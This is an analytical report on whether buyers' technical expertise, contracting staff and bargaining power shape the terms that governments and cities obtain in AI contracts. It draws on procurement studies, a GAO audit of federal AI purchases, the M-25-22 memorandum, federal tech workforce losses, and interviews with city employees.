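Decarolis and colleagues used the survey to divide competence into cooperation, incentives and skills. They could not estimate a separate causal effect for each, because a death could affect all three at once, but several pieces of evidence suggested that cooperation was the main driver. They argue that a complex purchase needs people with different knowledge to work together at every stage. If that holds for AI, a hospital could hire an excellent data scientist and gain little if its lawyers and doctors never talk to her.

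### When a manager dies before the award

A companion study, *Buyers' role in innovation procurement* (Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, 2021), is more closely related to technical expertise. It covers 1,750 federal research contracts worth $10.8 billion. The Department of Defense awarded most of them, so the sample includes much of what Bruce and colleagues left out. The researchers compared the number of patents from each contract (221 in all) with deaths among young, well-paid staff in the awarding office during the six months before the award. They treat these staff as likely managers because the death records don't give job titles.

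The main result is that a one-percentage-point increase in the share of such staff who died reduced patents per contract by 32.3%. Deaths were far rarer than that. The average share was 0.01%, and the 99th percentile was 0.21%. The estimate therefore implies about 8% fewer patents per contract in offices at the 99th percentile, and about 2% fewer where the share was 0.05%, which is higher than in most offices that had a death.

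Even these percentages are shaky. Most contracts produced no patent, and zero has no logarithm, so the authors added a billionth to every count before taking logs. They acknowledge that a different constant changes the size of the effect, but not its direction.

Other checks support the direction of the effect. The same contractor did worse when its contract came from an office that had just lost a manager, so the result isn't only due to weaker firms winning contracts. The estimate more than tripled without the largest quarter of offices, which suggests that small offices depend more on particular people. A city that relies on one employee for its AI knowledge is similarly vulnerable if that person leaves.

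The timing of the deaths also mattered. Deaths in the six months after the award had no clear effect on the number of patents, though they were associated with fewer citations from later patents. The authors conclude that buyers do most of their useful work before signing, when they define the need, design the competition and choose the winner. But patents are a poor measure of the work done after signing, when a buyer of AI would be reading logs and repeating tests.

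The best evidence that technical knowledge matters comes from a comparison within the Department of Defense. According to earlier research cited in the study, the Army and the Air Force rely more on project managers with technical knowledge, while the Navy's contracting officers mostly lack it. Managers' deaths reduced patents in the Army and Air Force but not in the Navy. The Army and Air Force also produced twice as many patents per project as the Navy (0.16 against 0.08). We would expect this pattern if the deaths deprived those two services of rare technical knowledge. However, the services also differ in what they buy and how they organise purchases, and the study cannot rule out other explanations, such as weaker scrutiny of every contract in an office after a death.

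In the staff survey, by contrast, a combined rating of skills and incentives had no detectable effect, though offices that reported better cooperation got more patents. Staff were rating their own bureau, so the rating may reflect their confidence more than their knowledge.

### Too few purchasing officers

Some of the apparent effect of expertise may come from staff having more time. Between 2000 and 2010, US federal spending on contracts rose from about $200 billion to more than $500 billion, while the number of contracting officers rose by 34%. These officers plan, negotiate and manage purchases. They know the rules and the market but usually leave technical requirements to others, so their numbers measure contracting capacity, not technical expertise.

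Warren (2014), in *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, used retirements to estimate what happens when contracting officers have more work. The sample has 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian offices over 11 years. He added the officer's workload to Bajari and Tadelis's model, in which filling gaps in a contract requires effort from the buyer. In his version, a busy officer leaves more gaps. Since the contract will then probably need renegotiating, the officer also has less reason to fix the price or to hold a full competition for a specification that may change.

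An earlier report, Warren and Huff (2012), *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms*, describes the method in detail. It compares each agency with itself in different years and controls for the number of purchases in 55 categories of goods and services. It also controls for officers' experience, because when an officer retires, the office can lose decades of knowledge as well as a worker. Retirements are useful here because pension rules largely determine when people leave. Warren and Huff found that staff were, if anything, slightly less likely to retire when their agency got busier.

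With 10% more contracting officers, they estimated, these things would change:

| Outcome | Typical level | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Contract open to all qualified bidders | 43% | Up about 4 points |
| Competition that excludes some bidders | 15% | Down about 5 points |
| Firm fixed price | 85% | Up about 1 point, not statistically significant |
| Contract later terminated | Under 1% | Down about 0.4 points |
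| Service contract later modified | 43% | Down about 2.5 points, weakly significant |
| Final cost | $2.4 million | Down 2–4%, not statistically significant |

The effect on competition is the clearest, although an ordinary regression did not detect it. The effect on cost is much less certain. Warren and Huff calculated that an average agency with 44 more officers would save about $15.5 million over 11 years after paying them, but that figure depends on an estimated effect on cost that was statistically indistinguishable from zero with the retirement method.

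Their separate analysis of 4.6 million defence contracts mostly agreed, except that busier defence officers used more fixed-price contracts, whereas busier civilian officers used fewer. So the model may correctly predict that overworked staff write worse contracts but be wrong about what those contracts look like.

### Prices, discretion and red tape

Studies of standard goods such as syringes, several of which Decarolis and colleagues summarise, compare prices because the product is the same whoever buys it. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti estimated that Italian public bodies would save 21% of their spending on such goods if they all paid the same prices as the tenth that pay least. They attributed 83% of the waste to inefficiency and 17% to corruption. In Russia, differences among purchasing officials and their organisations accounted for about 60% of the variation in what the state paid for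 the same product.

These gaps don't necessarily come from differences in product knowledge. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), who did the Russian research, used machine learning to group contracts by their text and compare similar ones. They argue that ineffective offices make bidding costly, for instance by demanding large deposits or bribes, so fewer firms bid and the office pays more for the same quality. An office like this could get better terms by simplifying its paperwork, without hiring engineers.

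Rules can also limit what good staff achieve. Bruce and colleagues note that US agencies funding private research generally can't take shares in the firm, collect royalties or write elaborate custom clauses, so experts are mostly limited to choosing between standard contract forms. In Nigeria, Rasul and Rogger found that public projects were more likely to be completed where managers gave officials more autonomy, and less likely where managers relied on incentives and monitoring. Decarolis and colleagues found no clear harm from incentives in US offices, and suggest that incentives may work differently where institutions are strong.

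Supervising the contractor may have better effects than supervising the official. Cabral and colleagues, as described by Bruce and colleagues, studied privately run prisons in Brazil where the government appointed a warden who could overrule the company. These prisons cost less than public ones, and their quality was at least as good. This is a good argument for oversight terms in contracts, but someone overseeing a fraud detector may need training to notice that it is getting worse, whereas a warden can see this in a prison.

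Experience does not always lead to tighter contracts. Warren and Huff cite two studies with opposite results. In one, oil companies moved towards flexible, cost-based contracts with drilling firms as they got to know the firms, perhaps because the hope of repeat business kept the drillers efficient. In the other, the US Air Force wrote more complete contracts for jet engines as it learned more. A hospital that knows its AI vendor well could plausibly do either, so a short contract does not prove that the buyer lacks expertise.

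### Skill, management or time

These studies often appear together as evidence that "competence" improves procurement, but they measure different things.

| Study | What it measures about the buyer | What that mostly captures |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce and colleagues | Relevant occupations within 100 miles of the project | Technical skill, though not how good anyone is |
| Decarolis and colleagues, on federal offices | Staff ratings of their unit's work | Management and cooperation, with some skill |
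| Decarolis and colleagues, on research buyers | Deaths of likely managers | Hard-to-replace people, who may be technical or not |
| Warren | Number of contracting officers | Staff time and contracting capacity |
| Best and colleagues | How well purchasing offices and officials perform | Efficiency, including how easy it is to bid |

Only Bruce and colleagues measure something close to in-house technical expertise, and their measure is crude because it treats a bureau with one junior physicist the same as one with fifty senior ones. The Army and Air Force result points in the same direction but depends on a comparison of three military services.

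Research on private firms adds a little support. Mayer and Salomon, also cited by Bruce and colleagues, found that an IT company was more willing to outsource risky mainframe projects when it had strong mainframe skills of its own, and concluded that this knowledge helped it foresee problems and check the results. This suggests that in-house technical staff and outside vendors can complement each other, which would matter for a university deciding whether to keep its own AI team after signing a contract.

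The distinction between skill and time affects whom an institution with a limited budget should hire. If Warren is right, a purchasing department that handles hundreds of software contracts might benefit more from another contracting officer than from an AI engineer. But the extra officer would not, if Bruce and colleagues are right, help the department take up oversight rights that nobody on its staff can use.

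### How well delays, prices and patents stand in for AI terms

Of the outcomes in these studies, only a cooperative agreement resembles an AI clause. It gives the buyer information, a part in decisions and often the power to stop the work, as an audit right and a stop button would. The other outcomes are less similar, and some could even lead to the wrong conclusion.

Judging contracts by their delays can make a careful buyer look worse. A hospital that insists on testing an AI system on its own patients before using it may well start later than a hospital that doesn't. Decarolis and colleagues partly address this by leaving out delays caused by extra work that the buyer requested. But if a vendor fails the tests in the original contract and has to try again, the extra weeks could still count as a delay.

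Price has a similar problem as a measure of contract quality. The informed buyer in the previous section's worked example paid more because it got an audit clause, so it would look less efficient in a study that compared prices without accounting for the clause. Comparing prices makes sense for syringes because there is little else to negotiate.

Renegotiation is a less reliable sign of a bad contract for AI systems than for roads, where it usually means that somebody missed something. A good buyer would reopen its contract after an update made its chatbot worse, while an overworked city that never noticed the change would have no renegotiations. Terminations are also ambiguous, since an expert buyer may be quicker to cancel a harmful product.

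Patents show that a firm invented something new, but not whether the result was safe, whether the agency could inspect it or whether anyone used it. They might still be useful evidence about custom AI development, where a buyer wants the vendor to solve a new problem, but of very little use for judging a licence for an existing product.

Data terms hardly appear at all. In the awards that Bruce and colleagues studied, the law gave the firm the inventions and the government a royalty-free licence, whichever form of award the agency chose. The agency's scientists therefore had no influence over ownership, however expert they were.

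Federal databases also record only the contracts that agencies signed, not the clauses they asked for and failed to get. Researchers therefore can't use them to tell whether a clause is missing because the agency didn't know to ask for it or because it lacked the leverage to get it. To find out, they need interviews, negotiating documents or a dispute that becomes public.

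## What have national governments been able to write into AI contracts?

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, provides some of the information missing from procurement databases. GAO's auditors studied 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government. They read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies had signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials who ran the purchases.

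The auditors chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the findings can't be generalised to all federal AI contracts. They picked Defense and Homeland Security partly because those departments had relatively mature ways of buying AI, which leaves out many agencies that were new to it. They also didn't score the clauses or compare buyers who had experts with buyers who had none.

Officials at all five agencies interviewed (the fifth was the Department of Commerce) said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The auditors chose problems that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed each one with all five, so the agreement is less striking than it sounds. The accounts are also self-reported, and an official whose project disappointed might find it easier to blame a shortage of data scientists than a bad plan.

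### Too few experts at the start

Veterans Affairs wanted a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims. Its officials told the auditors that they struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because they had limited technical expertise. Of the 13 purchases, this one has the most direct link between a shortage of experts and a particular step in buying. The problem arose before contract negotiations, when a buyer needs to know which errors matter most so that it can make vendors compete to reduce them.

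The same officials did recognise that the department's standard security clauses were out of date and did not protect veterans' information well enough, so they began writing fuller ones. They also said that government-wide standard wording would help. They could see what was wrong with a security clause, which many federal purchases contain, but found it harder to say what a good claims model would look like.

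The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, buys software that uses machine learning to spot unusual activity on computer networks. It relies on technical staff to supervise the vendor after the contract is signed. Officials said they had difficulty getting data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, which delayed their work on the purchase. It is unclear from their account whether the shortage also weakened the contract terms.

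### Two contracts at FEMA

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) missed out on useful terms in both of its purchases in the sample, apparently for different reasons.

One FEMA system estimated damage to buildings from aerial photographs taken after a disaster. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it could not share the model's outputs with other federal agencies or with the states, which officials said would be key to disaster recovery. A machine-learning engineer might well not have prevented this gap, since preventing it takes someone who knows who will need the results and a lawyer who can write the clause. GAO does not explain whether FEMA asked for the rights.

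FEMA's staff noticed that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They passed comments on accuracy to the vendor but kept no record of them, and FEMA then continued with the vendor for another 12 months. FEMA could have turned this knowledge into a contract requirement, such as a minimum accuracy for each region and type of building. Without a record, other FEMA teams that used the same contract may never have learned of these weaknesses.

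The other system used generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from future disasters. Officials used an existing contract because they decided they would miss key deadlines if they negotiated a new one. That limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. These officials knew what they wanted, so urgency explains the missing clause better than ignorance does. Extra data scientists would have helped only if they had sped up the ordinary contracting process, which Veterans Affairs leaders told the auditors can take two years. By February 2026 Homeland Security had retired both FEMA systems.

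### Project Maven's later contracts

Project Maven uses machine learning and computer vision to find potential military targets in geospatial imagery for people to assess. The Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. The programme relied on vendors delivering work every week, but officials found that they could not hold vendors to this without clear requirements in the contracts.

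Officials then set up teams that included computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers to inform the main decisions. Later contracts had more specific terms on data ownership. The programme is adding metrics and performance requirements for the models before it awards the next contracts. It also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones.

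In-house expertise plausibly contributed to these improvements, but the programme had other advantages. It could learn from its mistakes over several rounds of contracts, and it had enough money to pay competing vendors at the same time. A small agency with equally good engineers but only one purchase to make could not have done the same. The auditors don't report whether the stricter terms have improved the vendors' models.

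Engineers did not solve every problem either, because officials lacked contracting capacity. Officials were unsure how much of the vendors' intellectual property the government needed to keep later competitions open. They held a two-day summit on data rights with lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff, and afterwards still wanted more training on the clauses.

### Limiting vendors' access to chats

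GSA's USAi platform gives federal agencies access to chatbots and other tools built on several companies' models. GSA's contract language and privacy policy set out who owns the data and limit how vendors can access chat records.

GSA also repeatedly runs performance tests on leading models. Officials said they need the results to judge whether a new version is worth its price, which is often much higher. They are running reliability tests before awarding multiyear contracts. In negotiations, GSA can use the results to estimate what an upgrade is worth to it, which it could not do from a vendor's sales figures.

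The payment terms also reflect some knowledge of how people would use the product. GSA chose to pay for usage instead of buying a licence for every employee because it expected most employees would not use the chatbots much. It also arranged for prices to vary with the complexity of the expected use, so that agencies would not overpay for simple prompts.

But GSA has advantages that few buyers share. It buys for the whole federal government and negotiates joint price deals with the leading AI companies. It also offers several vendors' models side by side, which probably makes it easier to drop a vendor. For USAi, it could reuse terms that had worked in earlier AI purchases. Any of these advantages could explain the limits on chat data without help from engineers. The testing is harder to explain this way, because someone has to design the tests and understand the results.

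### When the buyer writes no requirement

Sometimes a contract has no AI terms because the buyer never set out to buy AI. GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor added an unrequested customer-service chatbot. Acquiring AI this way gets new features to staff quickly. But the auditors warn that a buyer without AI terms is more exposed if costs rise unexpectedly or the model becomes less reliable over time.

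Some agencies can make agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. The Defense Department, for example, can sign "other transaction agreements", and in July 2025 it signed one with each of four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements don't always include the protections that ordinary federal contracts contain by default, so officials must decide which ones to put in. Expert buyers can use this freedom to write good terms, but inexperienced buyers are more likely to leave something out.

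### Saying no

The Army considered an AI system to improve targeting in its new infantry combat vehicle, the XM-30. It received proposals with a licence fee of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet. The Army rejected them and is exploring more affordable licences.

In this case, the buyer had the authority to refuse and did so mainly because of money. Objecting to fees of half a billion dollars a year doesn't require an understanding of computer vision. Technical knowledge matters more when costs are less visible. Officials on another Army programme, Project Linchpin, said that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to run it for years.

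Veterans Affairs also abandoned a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It had commissioned the system from a single vendor after considering products already on the market, but retired it in January 2023, before putting it into production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. That decision depended on comparing the tools' performance, so it is better evidence of expertise than the Army's refusal, although cost mattered here too. The officials did not write down what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

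None of the four buying agencies systematically recorded lessons from AI purchases, and none of their policies required it. The agencies agreed to change this after GAO recommended it. Officials at every agency said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. Agencies that write so little down lose much of their expertise when staff leave.

### What M-25-22 requires

Federal agencies no longer have to invent every clause of their AI contracts, because *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually called M-25-22, sets out what those contracts must cover. This memorandum comes from the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees agencies' spending and management. It replaced one from the previous administration, and the White House promoted it in its *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) as removing burdensome reporting while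 still protecting privacy and government data.

The new rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, according to the National Law Review. They also apply when an agency exercises an option to extend an older contract after that date. They therefore did not govern any of the 44 audited contracts when agencies signed them.

Some of the terms are compulsory, while the budget office only encourages agencies to seek others or to consider them:

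| Class | Agencies must include | Agencies are encouraged to seek or consider |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A description of how the vendor examines, tests and validates the system. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or housing, compliance with the government's minimum risk practices. | A duty to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to go back to the old one if the new one fails. A duty to monitor the system and correct unacceptable behaviour. Notice of new AI features. |
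| Oversight | The ability to monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. Enough access and time for the agency's own tests. No ban on sharing the vendor's test results within the government. | Documentation that helps the agency explain the system's outputs and track its performance. |
| Data | A permanent ban on using non-public agency inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train public or commercial AI without explicit consent. Clear ownership. Protection against lock-in, such as the right to move data elsewhere. | Standard wording across contracts where possible. |

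The firmest terms in government AI contracts cover data. The most valuable safety protections against a changing model are optional, although the standard AI provider terms that Facchini read never guaranteed a stable model. An agency that wants the right to return to an earlier version has to know to ask for it and persuade the vendor to agree.

The budget office's rules exempt the intelligence agencies, AI that is part of a national security system, and common commercial products with AI built in. An ordinary word processor that suggests text is exempt, but one that an agency buys mainly for its AI features probably isn't. Project Maven and the XM-30 system may well fall under the national security exemption.

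The compulsory terms would have addressed some of the problems in the audit. FEMA's contract would have had to include a term on its rights in the data, though not necessarily the right to share outputs, and to let FEMA evaluate its planning tool regularly. A compulsory term can also strengthen an official's bargaining position in the way Muthoo describes, since a contracting officer can now tell a vendor that the training ban is not optional.

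However, the rules don't provide the staff to use these rights. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not be able to see it. To evaluate the benefits system this way, Veterans Affairs would have to collect past claims, establish the right decision for each, keep this data from the vendor and decide how many mistakes are acceptable. These tasks need the kind of expertise that its officials said they lacked.

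M-25-22 allows the vendor to run the tests if the agency watches closely and the results are detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce them where practicable. Agencies must also bring together a team from several fields for each purchase. The budget office suggests including people who know about procurement, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, law, budgeting and data, but an agency that doesn't employ them has to find them elsewhere.

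The memorandum also makes future contracts weaker evidence of expertise, since a training ban that appears in nearly all of them will probably be there because the rule requires it. Optional terms, such as the right to return to an old version, should be better evidence.

### Losing technical staff

Just as these rules arrived, the government lost many of the people who might have applied them. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 employees in technology, data and telecommunications jobs left between 20 January and 31 December 2025, a net loss of 17,228 after new hiring. Only about 450 of those who left were laid off. Many others retired, resigned or accepted an offer to leave, though many former federal employees dispute that their departures were voluntary.

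GSA also closed 18F, a team of technologists that helped other agencies buy, build and integrate digital services, so those agencies lost a source of advice that didn't come from a vendor. According to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025), the closure affected about 85 people, and GSA's leadership described the team as "non-critical".

The team's record was mixed. GSA (2024) celebrated 455 completed projects for 34 agencies, but that count doesn't show whether the agencies got better contracts. Government auditors found that 18F broke federal rules in its early years and cost more than it earned in fees. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that GSA had misled agencies about whether Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, met a security standard. Federal News Network reports that the team had since regained some of its customers' trust.

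The tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), provides the most detailed evidence of how staff losses affected AI work. It lost about 40% of its IT staff in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The Washington Times (2026), citing a separate GAO audit, reported that the agency's procurement office, which handles contracts for AI tools, also lost 40% of its staff. Half of the chief technology officer's AI team had left by May 2025, two of its contracts had not been renewed, and the office suspended 10 of its 11 projects.

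The IRS's research and analytics division, one of the agency's heaviest users of AI, lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. The agency rehired some staff, but FedScoop reports that many of them moved to other work to fill gaps. In a passage quoted by CDO Magazine, the auditors concluded that the cuts, the plans for more AI and the lack of a plan to fill the skills gaps together raised the risk of failure. They recommended that the IRS make such a plan, and it agreed.

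This is good evidence that losing staff can stop AI projects, but much weaker evidence about contract terms, because we don't know what clauses the managers of a suspended project would have negotiated. The IRS also lost contracting and technical staff at the same time, so we can't tell from its experience which loss mattered more.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development cut its workforce by 29% and ended 144 contracts in 2025, about a fifth of them for IT. FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (2026) reports that one local housing agency could not get into the department's payment system for three months after hiring a new director, because it took time to find an employee with the right to grant access. The local agency used its reserves to pay salaries and could not pay some contractors. The department is now rolling out an AI tool to review how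 recipients spend their grants, and nobody has yet examined whether it can supervise the vendor.

The shortage may directly weaken oversight at the Agriculture Department. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead there, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in charge of AI tasks had become "untenable" because the department lacked the staff and contract support. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges, monitor them continuously and expect vendors to improve their tools. This is one official's opinion, and officials from other agencies at the event were more confident about human oversight.

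Some agencies also lost so many purchasing staff that they could no longer perform basic procurement functions, according to Tillipman and Schooner. One example is the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, where procurement processing halted in February 2025 after layoffs. A separate GAO report documented large losses of civilian staff at the Defense Department and inconsistent evaluation of the effects. That report did not examine individual purchases, according to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026). The law firm behind the article nevertheless expects slower awards and contract administration.

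### Hiring again

The administration has since tried to rebuild. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management launched the Tech Force, which places technologists, mostly early in their careers, in agencies for two years. The Pentagon added its own branch, "War Force", in June 2026 (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). In August the personnel office told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal for at least a third of outside hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*).

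The Tech Force had about 10 people at work in May 2026 and about 60 in June. By November it had around 500, half of its goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials elsewhere in government blamed the slow start on lengthy onboarding and veterans' preference rules in hiring. The 500 recruits equal about 3% of the net loss of technology staff in 2025, though agencies have also been hiring in other ways.

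The new staff may also need time before they can buy well. If newcomers first have to learn how an organisation works, as Cohen and Levinthal suggest, an engineer might spend much of a two-year term learning this, then leave before the contract she helped to write comes up for renewal. Recruits with recent industry experience could still improve a purchase quickly if the agency brings them in while it is writing the requirements.

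The departures might eventually allow a test like the studies of deaths and retirements, but a poorer one. Engineers, lawyers and contracting officers left together, many by choice, and M-25-22 took effect during the same year, so a simple comparison of contracts before and after could not separate the effects of these changes. Comparing agencies that lost many engineers with agencies that lost few would be more informative, looking at the optional terms they obtained for similar products and whether they carried out their tests.

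### The United Kingdom

British auditors have described similar shortages. Most of the government bodies that the National Audit Office surveyed for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) said that a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI. In *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025), the office found that departments lacked people with both digital and commercial skills and did not fully use their existing digital expertise when dealing with suppliers. If that is right, some departments could improve their contracts without hiring anyone, by involving their own engineers earlier in the purchase.

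The government's *State of digital government review* (2025) linked the shortages partly to uncompetitive pay and limits on headcount, which encouraged public bodies to rely on contractors and outside suppliers. A department in that position may also need outside help to supervise those contractors and suppliers.

A government's contract terms can be hard to judge from outside. In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, chose a group led by the US company Palantir to supply its Federated Data Platform, under a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. When NHS England first published the contract, it blacked out most of the nearly 600 pages. The contract covers software for connecting and analysing health service data, so it is only a partial parallel to buying an AI model.

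NHS England says that Palantir may process the data only on its instructions and cannot use it for the company's own purposes. UK data protection law already requires a contract to restrict any company that processes personal data on another organisation's behalf, so a buyer with no engineers would have been entitled to the same basic protection.

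## Why are cities refused terms they know to ask for?

A city usually has less money and fewer specialists than a national government, and no central budget office to make a clause compulsory, so a vendor can refuse the terms its staff ask for. The interviews by Johnson and colleagues give the fullest account of how this happens.

The researchers spoke to employees for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024. They asked the employees to walk through an AI purchase, real or imagined, then describe what had gone wrong in past purchases. They also read the cities' procurement handbooks, contract templates and AI policies when they could get them.

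The researchers found the cities through their own contacts and asked employees to introduce colleagues, which skewed the sample towards large cities. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and only three in cities of fewer than 200,000. Most had technology jobs, so their cities were probably better prepared than the typical city. The researchers didn't interview vendors, so we have only the cities' side of every refusal.

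### Not knowing what to ask

Employees in cities without standards for buying AI were often unsure what to ask a vendor. "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," one procurement specialist said. Vendors often left out basic information unless someone asked for it. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might invent answers, and never discussed accuracy with the vendor.

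Staff learned much of what they knew about AI from sales representatives and their demonstrations. One employee believed the city had never bought any AI, though colleagues knew it had.

In-house experts would probably help most with this problem, because the missing questions were easy to ask. One employee who had tested a chatbot before would have asked about invented answers.

### Asking, but not understanding the answer

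Jennifer, who runs the privacy programme in a large city (all names are pseudonyms), knew what to ask for. Her department requested performance figures such as R-squared but could not tell whether the figures were good.

R-squared measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model's predictions account for. The formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average).

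Suppose a city helpline gets 80, 100 and 120 calls on three days, and a model predicts 90, 100 and 110. The squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the average add up to 800, so R-squared is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. A perfect model would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0. But if the helpline's manager can score 0.8 by copying last week's numbers, the city has no reason to buy the model.

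Jennifer said that someone needed the "technical acumen" to decide what was acceptable. Standard vendor questionnaires, such as the one from the GovAI Coalition, a network of governments, deliberately leave that decision to each city. Because there are few shared tests for public-sector uses, vendors also measured performance on their own private data, and staff could not easily compare the vendors' figures. Several employees wanted an outside body to vet the systems.

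### Asking, understanding and being refused

Other employees knew what they wanted and why, and vendors still turned them down, often by claiming intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues record who described each refusal, so we can match the refusals to the size of the employees' cities:

| What the vendor refused | Employees who described it | Size of their cities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures broken down, for example by demographic group | 3 | All large |
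| Access to data the vendor had collected on staff or residents | 3 | All large |
| Information on copyrighted material in the training data | 2 | Both large |
| Information on whether it would train models on city data | 2 | One medium, one large |
| Letting the city opt out of new AI features | 2 | One medium, one large |
| Letting the city opt out of AI training on its data | 3 | One medium, two large |
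| Adequate training for city staff | 2 | One small, one large |

These numbers are too small to show how common each refusal is, and two employees may have described the same vendor. Small cities may appear only once because the study included few of them or because they asked for less. But the table shows that neither size nor knowledge was enough to get a city the terms it wanted. The employees who could not get separate accuracy figures were a senior IT manager, a chief privacy officer and an IT analyst, who presumably knew that a system can be accurate overall and still fail often for one group of residents.

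The vendors may have refused for several reasons. A firm that rents its language model from another company may not know what data went into it. Measuring accuracy for each group costs money, and the results might be embarrassing. A vendor that expects to make the sale anyway has little reason to do the extra work.

A city's leverage also depended on the product. Six employees said they struggled to disable AI features, such as new productivity tools in office software, in technology their cities depended on. By contrast, one city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. A city can change its video-call provider fairly easily, but replacing the software that runs its email and documents could take years.

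Some vendors did cooperate. One vendor of autonomous drones told a city where the drones were less accurate, and the city changed its rules to avoid using them there.

Public bodies had trouble getting this information well before the chatbot boom. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman sent public records requests to 42 agencies in 23 US states about six predictive algorithms, used for purposes such as policing and child welfare. In almost every case, they received too little information to judge how the algorithm worked or how fair it was. Companies' trade secrecy claims were a problem, but a bigger one was that agencies often had no adequate records to release. By 2024, some cities were asking vendors for this information before buying, but vendors still often refused.

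### The power to reject a purchase

Rebecca is the chief data and analytics officer of a medium-sized city whose council had adopted a policy requiring an AI review before any AI purchase. A vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". The policy did not accept that answer, and she rejected the purchase.

In other cities, the people who ran the AI reviews could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

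Reviewers with and without a veto could both see that a vendor's answer was inadequate, but only those with a veto could act on it. This is the study's most relevant finding on whether expertise changes what buyers get. Rebecca said that a council-adopted policy gave her "some leverage", much as Muthoo's negotiators gain by limiting their own freedom to concede.

But Rebecca never got the performance figures. She kept her city from buying a system it could not judge, and the vendor lost one sale but kept the figures secret. Johnson and colleagues don't describe a vendor that gave in because a reviewer had a veto, though some cities negotiated safeguards.

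Her decision also required little technical knowledge, because the vendor had refused to answer. If it had reported an R-squared of 0.75, she would have faced the same question as Jennifer. Clients need expertise to judge a vendor's answer, though authority is enough when the vendor won't give one.

A veto over new purchases also doesn't help much with old ones. Rebecca has a veto, but she was one of the three employees who described vendors refusing, under existing contracts, to let a city opt out of AI training on its data. Hers is the only veto that the study describes in detail. Cities that give reviewers this power may well already care more about AI risks, so we can't attribute every difference between them and other cities to the veto.

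### Testing a gunshot detector without the vendor

Hana, an IT analyst in a large city, worked in a department that wanted to check whether its AI gunshot detector was still effective. The vendor didn't share evaluations or explain how to do one, so she and her colleagues developed their own metrics and monitored the system themselves.

Measuring the accuracy of a gunshot detection system is hard. A city can estimate false alarms by checking how often police find shell casings or a victim after an alert. Missed gunshots are harder to count because the city learns of them only from other sources, such as emergency calls. Someone has to combine these records and decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

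Expertise can partly make up for a lack of leverage here, because the city can compare alerts with its own police records without the vendor's permission. This comparison can give the city a reason to cancel the contract or ask for a lower price, though it does not improve the detector.

All four employees who said they evaluated systems themselves worked in large cities, so city size may explain why they did so as well as expertise does. Seven others, from cities of all sizes, thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job. Relying on the vendor is risky, since vendors have little reason to report that their product is getting worse. Hugo, a chief information officer, preferred that his city run the tests, partly because his staff learned from them.

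### Purchases that never reach the experts

Experts can't improve a purchase they never see. Cities let staff make small purchases without a formal process because, as a procurement director named Olivia explained, price was a way to sort risky projects from safe ones. This makes sense for school buses, but an AI tool can be both cheap and risky. Hugo's city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

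Donated systems can avoid review altogether. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift. Mari, a senior IT manager, said her city sends even donations through a central review and requires a contract for each one. Hana's city built its AI review into the online system that staff already used for purchases, so she was fairly confident of catching any AI. Neither change required hiring, and both probably made the cities' existing experts more useful.

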